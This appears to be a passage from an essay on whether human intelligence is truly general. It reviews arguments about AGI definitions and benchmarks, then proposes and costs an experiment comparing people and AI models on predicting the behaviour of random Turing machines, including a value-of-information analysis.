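Even if the claim is true, people might not understand a superintelligence in time for it to matter. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in 1517 who saw the design for a modern air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A patient teacher could presumably have explained this to them, so the design was not beyond human understanding, but without the teacher they could not have predicted the solution or recognised it.

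### Humans as the target for research

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence set the human range of abilities as the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this range is not general and leaves out useful tasks people can't do. They instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the goal. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end.

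Learning speed is a sensible thing to measure, but measuring it still requires a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 2 hours and surgery in 40, while another takes 10 hours for each. To say which learns faster overall, somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks outside the human range count only if they have "utility", which they leave others to define. Their definition also still depends on humans, since the system must be able to beat humans at everything humans do, which is a more demanding goal than many of the ones the researchers reject.

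Whether humans are general doesn't settle what researchers should aim for. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of human-level AI contains a choice about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Some definitions leave out physical tasks, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an ordinary home and make coffee. The paper accepts such choices but argues that the public should have a say in them. A company that believed humans are specialised could still decide to match human abilities because customers want to buy them.

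Another reason to want a general machine is that general intelligence seems to have worked well for people. Klotz (2026) replies in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that we cannot yet conclude this from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. That is about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces dangers of its own making.

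The comparison is uneven, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Human-like general intelligence is also so recent that the oldest surviving groups must lack it. Klotz's narrower claim, that nobody knows whether such intelligence helps a species last, is reasonable and compatible with humans being completely general.

### AI as already general

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence has arrived. They think today's large language models qualify by the standard people apply to one another. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the university, they require strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject,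 because no person has either, and they don't require a human-like way of thinking.

They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The expert level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the leading models have already reached the first two levels.

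Chen and his co-authors openly assume that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody has it as coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage quoted in a comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Chen also states the conclusion conditionally, saying that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. This conditional claim would still hold if humans turned out to be specialised, since people and models could lack generality to a similar degree, but the announcement that machines now have general intelligence would not.

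The comparison with people also has problems. Chen and his co-authors say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for models. It is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for people, because we know a lot about what else a person who can hold a conversation can do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit. A quick look is enough in a shop, but not if you know that people have spent years making convincing imitations.

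Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a shift in the *Nature* piece's definition. It starts from almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics mention control of the body, the piece dismisses this as human-centred bias. Kenny Easwaran thought some minds are too different from ours for either to be "more general" than the other.

A Turing test result from March 2025 shows why the standard matters. Johnson reports that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. A perfect imitation would have been picked about as often as a person. The judges must have relied on signs of humanity that the model displayed better than people did, so the test was a poor guide to the rest of its abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI's abilities will remain uneven.

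AI models weaken part of Armstrong's case, even though their abilities are uneven. In 2014, he thought the history of AI should lower people's estimates of how feasible general intelligence is, because its successes had been narrow, such as chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving. By 2026, single models could converse, write programs and solve advanced problems in several sciences. They resemble neither his balanced mind nor his specialist with only a bare minimum of other abilities. They also make humans less important as proof that broadly capable machines are possible.

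The seven arguments rely on different senses of "general", and one of them on none:

| Argument | Sense of "general" it needs | Effect if humans aren't general in that sense |
|---|---|---|
| Humans prove that human-level machines are possible | Human range | Can't arise, since humans meet this standard by definition |
| A general system is the best route to strength in one domain | Learning | It loses its best-known example, but could still be true of machines |
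| Machines that design better machines could cause an intelligence explosion | None, only enough skill to build the first such machine | None |
| AI will shoot past the human level once it has the right algorithm | Learning, from a single algorithm that nearly all humans have | It loses its reason for expecting one sudden jump |
| No mind could understand what humans in principle cannot | Ability to find an explanation for anything that has one | It fails |
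| Matching humans is the right target for research | Human range, treated as complete generality | The target needs another justification, such as usefulness |
| AI already counts as general | Human range, at the level of one person | Models may still match people, but neither would be general |

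## What the experiment would take and what its result could change

Several of these arguments would hold whatever a test found about humans, so it is hard to dismiss the commenter's question from 2014 about what anyone would decide differently after seeing the result. The answer depends partly on how good a test one could build and how much it would cost.

### Two earlier proposals

Rolf Nelson (2008) sketched a contest of this kind in a blog post called *The World's Simplest Intelligence Test*, six years before Armstrong's post. A judge generates random programs, and a human champion and a computer champion each get a fixed time to say whether a program would halt within some very large number of steps. If they disagree, the judge runs the program to find out who was right.

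The step limit gets around Turing's proof because a computer can always determine whether a program halts within a trillion steps. At a billion steps per second, running that many takes about 17 minutes.

Nelson thought the computer would obviously win. Nick Tarleton commented that the contest seemed to test serial speed and, to a lesser extent, a few rules of thumb. Nelson replied that with enough programs and enough time, every possible rule of thumb would eventually be useful. For instance, some random program is equivalent to one that finds the winning move in a game of Go and halts if the move's column number is even. He admitted that nobody could run enough programs to find many interesting ones like that.

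Tarleton's objection seems right for any practical version of the contest. A computer could run each program for a minute and answer "no" if it was still running. This method would almost never be wrong, because programs that run for a long time rarely stop later, and it requires no insight into the programs.

*General intelligence test*, the 2013 post apparently by Armstrong, proposes nearly the opposite. The tester doesn't announce the topic and may change the rules or even cheat. Anyone who knows the questions in advance can write an algorithm that answers them, but if the topic could be anything, only a general intelligence can be confident of coping.

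The post describes this as a test for machines, but it would work for people too. The post doesn't define performing "stupidly", though a commenter suggested that it means failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals. A human tester will probably choose subjects that people have heard of, and choosing by coin toss would avoid this bias. A tester could combine the two proposals by drawing the tasks at random and not telling the participants what kind of task to expect.

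### Drawing the machines

The tester has to know the right answers. Blanchard and colleagues have published a list of all 181,385,789 five-state machines in their enumeration, with the proven halting status of each. About 73% never halt, so a participant who always answers "never" would score about 73%.

In a random draw of 60 machines from this list, about 58 would halt early or fall into a loop that a simple program can detect, and only about two would need the closed-set methods. The tester could instead draw 20 machines that halt, 20 that loop and 20 that need closed sets, and weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose a participant correctly judges 90% of the machines that halt, 80% of those that loop and 55% of the rest. The three kinds make up about 27%, 70% and 3% of the list, so she would score about 82% on a random draw. The separate scores also show which kinds of machine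 she can't judge reliably.

The tester adds hard machines, but the weights correct for that. The tester never removes a machine because people failed on it, so the test is not limited to tasks that people can do.

A five-state machine is hardly "complicated", though. Nobody has a complete list for fifty states, but Nelson's step limit works for machines of any size. Participants who have computers would also need larger machines, since they could determine whether any five-state machine halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps.

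### What people see and what they may use

Half of the tasks could show the rule table and half only the output. For the output-only tasks, the tester can draw programs by coin toss, as Legg and Veness did for AIQ, preferably on two different reference machines in case one suits people. Participants could then continue each sequence, as participants did in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026). Asking for ten more binary symbols instead of one cuts the chance of a perfect blind guess from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,024.

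A yes-or-no question about halting gives no credit for partial understanding, so it would be better to ask for a shortcut as well. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give one for Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody can prove runs forever. At certain moments its tape holds *a* ones, then a zero, then another block of ones. If the second block has an even length, 2*b*, the machine later returns to the same arrangement with *a* + 2 ones in the first block and 3*b* + 2 in the second. For example, it goes from blocks of 0 and 4 to blocks of 2 and 8 after 47 steps, and to blocks of 4 and 14 after another 111. A participant who found this rule could predict the tape after those 158 steps with two lines of arithmetic, even though the rule doesn't settle whether the machine ever halts.

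Thinking time can matter a great deal, as *RE-Bench* found with seven machine learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. Those agents are now out of date, but a test with a single time limit could still easily mislead. Participants should have a minute for some machines and ten minutes for others, and a few people should have a whole day.

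Tools matter as much as time. One group could work in their heads, another with pencil and paper, and a third with a computer and an ordinary programming language, but no internet, AI model or ready-made program for analysing Turing machines. Ready-made programs are excluded because a good one can solve the problems without the person's help. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games whose rules players have to discover, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had written around it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the same software. The 97.1% score depended at least as much on those researchers as on the model, and a person's score with somebody else's halting program would depend at least as much on the programmer as on the person.

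### Comparison programs and scoring

A raw score of 82% means little when a fixed answer gets 73%. A simple correction measures how far the participant gets from the fixed answer towards the best known predictor:

adjusted score = (participant − fixed answer) / (best predictor − fixed answer)

On the five-state list, the best predictor gets 100%, so the participant with 82% gets (82 − 73) / (100 − 73), or one third.

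The best predictor is the right upper limit for scores, but comparing people with it directly would be unfair. A person who works through one step per second can do 300 steps in five minutes. For a fairer comparison, the tester could give a program the same 300 steps plus a loop detector. If the person does better, speed can't be the reason, which would answer Tarleton's objection. Programs called deciders would also suit this comparison. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders that each specialise in one kind of endless behaviour and answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". People should also be allowed to answer "unknown", perhaps for half a point, so that they don't have to guess.

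For the output tasks, the experiment could compare people with the prediction methods in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026): a weighted mixture of every program in a small language, statistical methods that look at up to eight previous bits, and a small neural network. The paper's 128-bit sequences come from four chosen families of rules, such as repeating patterns, so a test of Armstrong's claim would have to use sequences generated by random programs instead.

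One opponent should also search about as little as people do. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), people learned rules for transforming lists from up to ten examples. A model that proposed five candidate rules at a time matched their accuracy far better than a program that searched through up to 500,000. People may succeed by making a few good guesses, but those guesses could be much worse on random programs, where experience is a poor guide to what is likely.

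Current AI models should take the test as well, with the same instructions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) did this with a game that people played on a screen and models played as text.

### How many people, and at what price

The Good and Evil experiment had 20 participants, and its margin of error for the difference between people and Q-learning was about ±0.07. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so 80 would halve it if scores varied as much as before. People can do many short tasks in one session. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 46 of the 50 people recruited completed 100 games each in about an hour, so a few spare recruits per group would probably be enough to replace those who don't finish.

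Two recent benchmarks show what participants cost. *ARC-AGI-3* reports paying members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and people tried about nine games on average. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports almost the same rates for an earlier set of puzzles. Programmers cost more, and The Decoder reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, assumed $150 an hour for human experts in a recent cost comparison.

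| Group | People | Time each | Pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their heads | 80 | 90 minutes | $115 to $185 a session | $9,200 to $14,800 |
| Pencil and paper | 80 | 90 minutes | $115 to $185 a session | $9,200 to $14,800 |
| Computer | 80 programmers | 90 minutes | $150 an hour | $18,000 |
| Computer, long tasks | 20 programmers | 8 hours | $150 an hour | $24,000 |
| All groups | 260 | | | $60,400 to $71,600 |

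The $185 assumes the highest fee and nine bonuses. The total covers only payments to participants. Staff, premises and building the test would be extra, and might well cost more than those payments. The number of participants is realistic, since 407 people took part in the tests for *ARC-AGI-2* and 486 in those for *ARC-AGI-3*.

Bonuses need some care because participants may misunderstand them. A few people in the *ARC-AGI-3* sessions apparently did, and skipped through the games looking for easy ones. The researchers excluded those sessions. Anyone testing human limits should write down the rule for such exclusions beforehand. Otherwise they might remove people who gave up because the machines were too hard.

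Testing the AIs would probably cost less than testing the people. Redwood Research estimates that when current models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, they cost roughly 3% of what people would. But the cost depends on the model and the task, and a full *ARC-AGI-3* run with a leading model cost tens of thousands of dollars when the benchmark was released.

### When a result is worth paying for

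The value of information is how much better one expects to do by choosing after seeing a result instead of before. A result that couldn't change the choice has no value in this sense.

Suppose a funder can support only one of two research programmes. Programme G is based on the assumption that ability lies on one scale, and is worth 10 if it does and 5 if it doesn't. Programme N is based on the opposite assumption, and is worth 4 if there is one scale and 8 if there isn't. If the funder thinks the probability of one scale is 0.7, G is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average and N is worth 5.2, so the funder chooses G.

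A funder who knew the truth would get 10 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, for an average of 9.4. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.9 to the funder, and no experiment can be worth more than that.

Armstrong's test would be far from perfect. Suppose people score well with probability 0.3 if there is one scale and 0.1 if there isn't. A good score raises the funder's probability from 0.7 to 0.875, which only confirms the choice of G. A poor score lowers it to about 0.645. The funder should switch to N only if the probability falls below 1/3, where the two programmes are worth the same. The funder should choose G after either result, so the test is worth nothing to this funder.

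A funder who starts closer to 1/3 is in a different position:

| Probability of one scale before the test | Choice without the test | After a good score | After a poor score | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | G | 0.875, stays with G | 0.645, stays with G | 0 |
| 0.35 | G | 0.618, stays with G | 0.295, switches to N | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | N | 0.429, switches to G | 0.163, stays with N | 0.12 |

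If the funder's probability is 0.35, G is worth 6.75 without the test. With the test, the funder gets 8.09 on average after a good score and 6.82 after a poor one. A good score has a probability of 0.17, so the overall average is about 7.04, an improvement of 0.29. The last row is closer to Armstrong's view, since a good score would have surprised him. With these numbers, the test has some value only if the funder's probability is between about 0.14 and 0.39, and it is never worth more than 0.4.

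Whether 0.29 units is enough to justify the test depends on how much a unit is worth. At $1 million per unit, the test is worth about $285,000, several times the payments to participants. At $100,000 per unit, the test is worth $28,500, and the funder shouldn't pay for it.

The probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 are invented, and the gap between them is probably too large, since people might do about equally well on average whether or not there is one scale. In that case the test would be useless to anybody making this choice. The test could change the mind of the funder who starts at 0.7 only if people had more than an 80% chance of scoring well if there is one scale, and still only a 10% chance if there isn't.

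Adding Armstrong's unannounced domains could make the test more informative. If the same people and AI models were tested on random machines and several unrelated domains, the researchers could check whether those that score higher on one also tend to score higher on the others. This would require more sessions and more money.

### Ranking questions by how much they change forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which questions about AI are worth answering. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely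 each event was and how much it would change their own forecast.

The researchers scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower the estimate to 5%. If uncertainty is measured as entropy, learning whether the event happens removes about 14% of it on average. A question about a dramatic event scores badly if the event is very unlikely, because the forecaster doesn't expect to learn much from the answer.

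Real questions mostly scored much lower. The highest-scoring of the 23 compared, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, averaged 6.34%. A question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence averaged 0.14%, and one about a famous Turing test bet averaged 0.27%. If these superforecasters would learn so little from machines matching people, they would presumably learn even less from how people score on random Turing machines. The figures are rough because they come from only eight superforecasters. The superforecasters were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, and the experts in the study tended to care more than they did about what AI systems can do.

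McCaslin and colleagues measure how much people would change their minds, whereas the funder's case measures whether a test would improve a choice. Working out whether people would act differently after changing their minds takes a separate step. For the funder who starts at 0.7, Armstrong's test would remove about 4% of the uncertainty about whether there is one scale, but it is worth nothing because the funder's choice stays the same.

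### The same choices in 2014 and 2026

In 2014, nearly all the evidence about broad intelligence came from people, since nobody could give one program a hundred unrelated tasks and expect sensible answers. A surprising result about humans might have changed some views about whether general AI was feasible.

Researchers can now give AI systems the test. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests whether leading language models can tell if programs halt on every possible input, and uses software to check the proofs. This is much like Nelson's contest without the human champion. Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a system built on the Gemini model that tracks a Turing machine's tape and state without using its rule table, proposes a shortcut, tests it by simulation, and writes a proof that the program Lean can check. The system found and proved new shortcuts for eleven of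 the 1,094 six-state machines that were unsolved in August 2026. The researchers knew of no earlier analysis of those eleven.

The shortcuts reduce whether each machine halts to an arithmetic question that is still open. People also designed the system's stages and gave it a simulator, so it didn't work unaided either. But its results are direct evidence about whether machines can find order in strange programs, while a human score would be evidence only by analogy.

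In 2014, the human test would have been of some use to a researcher choosing which AI risks to study, if the choice depended on whether general AI was possible at all. But a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* pointed out at the time that narrow AI deserves more attention if there is a reasonable chance that a dangerous narrow system will arrive before a dangerous general one. Tests of what current systems can do are much better evidence about which will arrive first than human scores are.

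The choice between funding general and specialised systems has changed in a similar way. A funder can give both kinds the same job and compare their results and costs. METR did something like this when it let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on computing to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version people had already improved many times. METR wanted to compare AI with human work, but a funder could add a specialised program to the same trial.

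New data on people would help most with human baselines, the measurements of human performance that researchers compare AI against. Good baselines are scarce. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, but it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). The measured times have biases too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. The averages also include only successful attempts, which were 286 out of about 460 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

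The motivation of the people used as a baseline can greatly change the result. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from an absurd result of comparing Claude with METR's human baselines. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude 4.5 Opus falls to 35.9 minutes. But the post's forecast of when AI reaches the human level moves only from early to late 2026, so a better baseline would make little difference to anyone planning more than a year ahead.

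### The case for running it

The value-of-information argument is strongest against a large experiment meant only to settle whether intelligence lies on one scale. A smaller experiment with several uses is easier to defend. The payments come to less than $75,000, and the human scores would remain useful after the AI models in the comparison were out of date. Researchers could give each new model the same kinds of machines and compare it with people who had worked under the same conditions.

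The test would also fill a gap in existing baselines, because a baseline from random programs would include tasks that people fail. Researchers kept a game in *ARC-AGI-3* only if at least two of ten people could finish it. People tried 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135. The new baseline would need the details listed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use.

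Armstrong wanted the experiment to expose doubtful metaphors. Good arguments can do some of this without an experiment, for example by showing that "human-level" and "able to do anything" mean different things. But people who ignore that distinction might find a graph harder to ignore, especially if human scores fell almost to chance a few bits beyond the easiest programs. Scores that stayed high would be just as awkward for those who call people ridiculously specialised.

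A pilot with twenty people using pencil and paper would cost $2,300 to $3,700 at the *ARC-AGI-3* rates, and would show whether the full test was worth its price. Before paying for another 240 people, the researchers would need harder machines if nearly all of the twenty were right about nearly every machine, or easier ones if nearly all did no better than the fixed answer.
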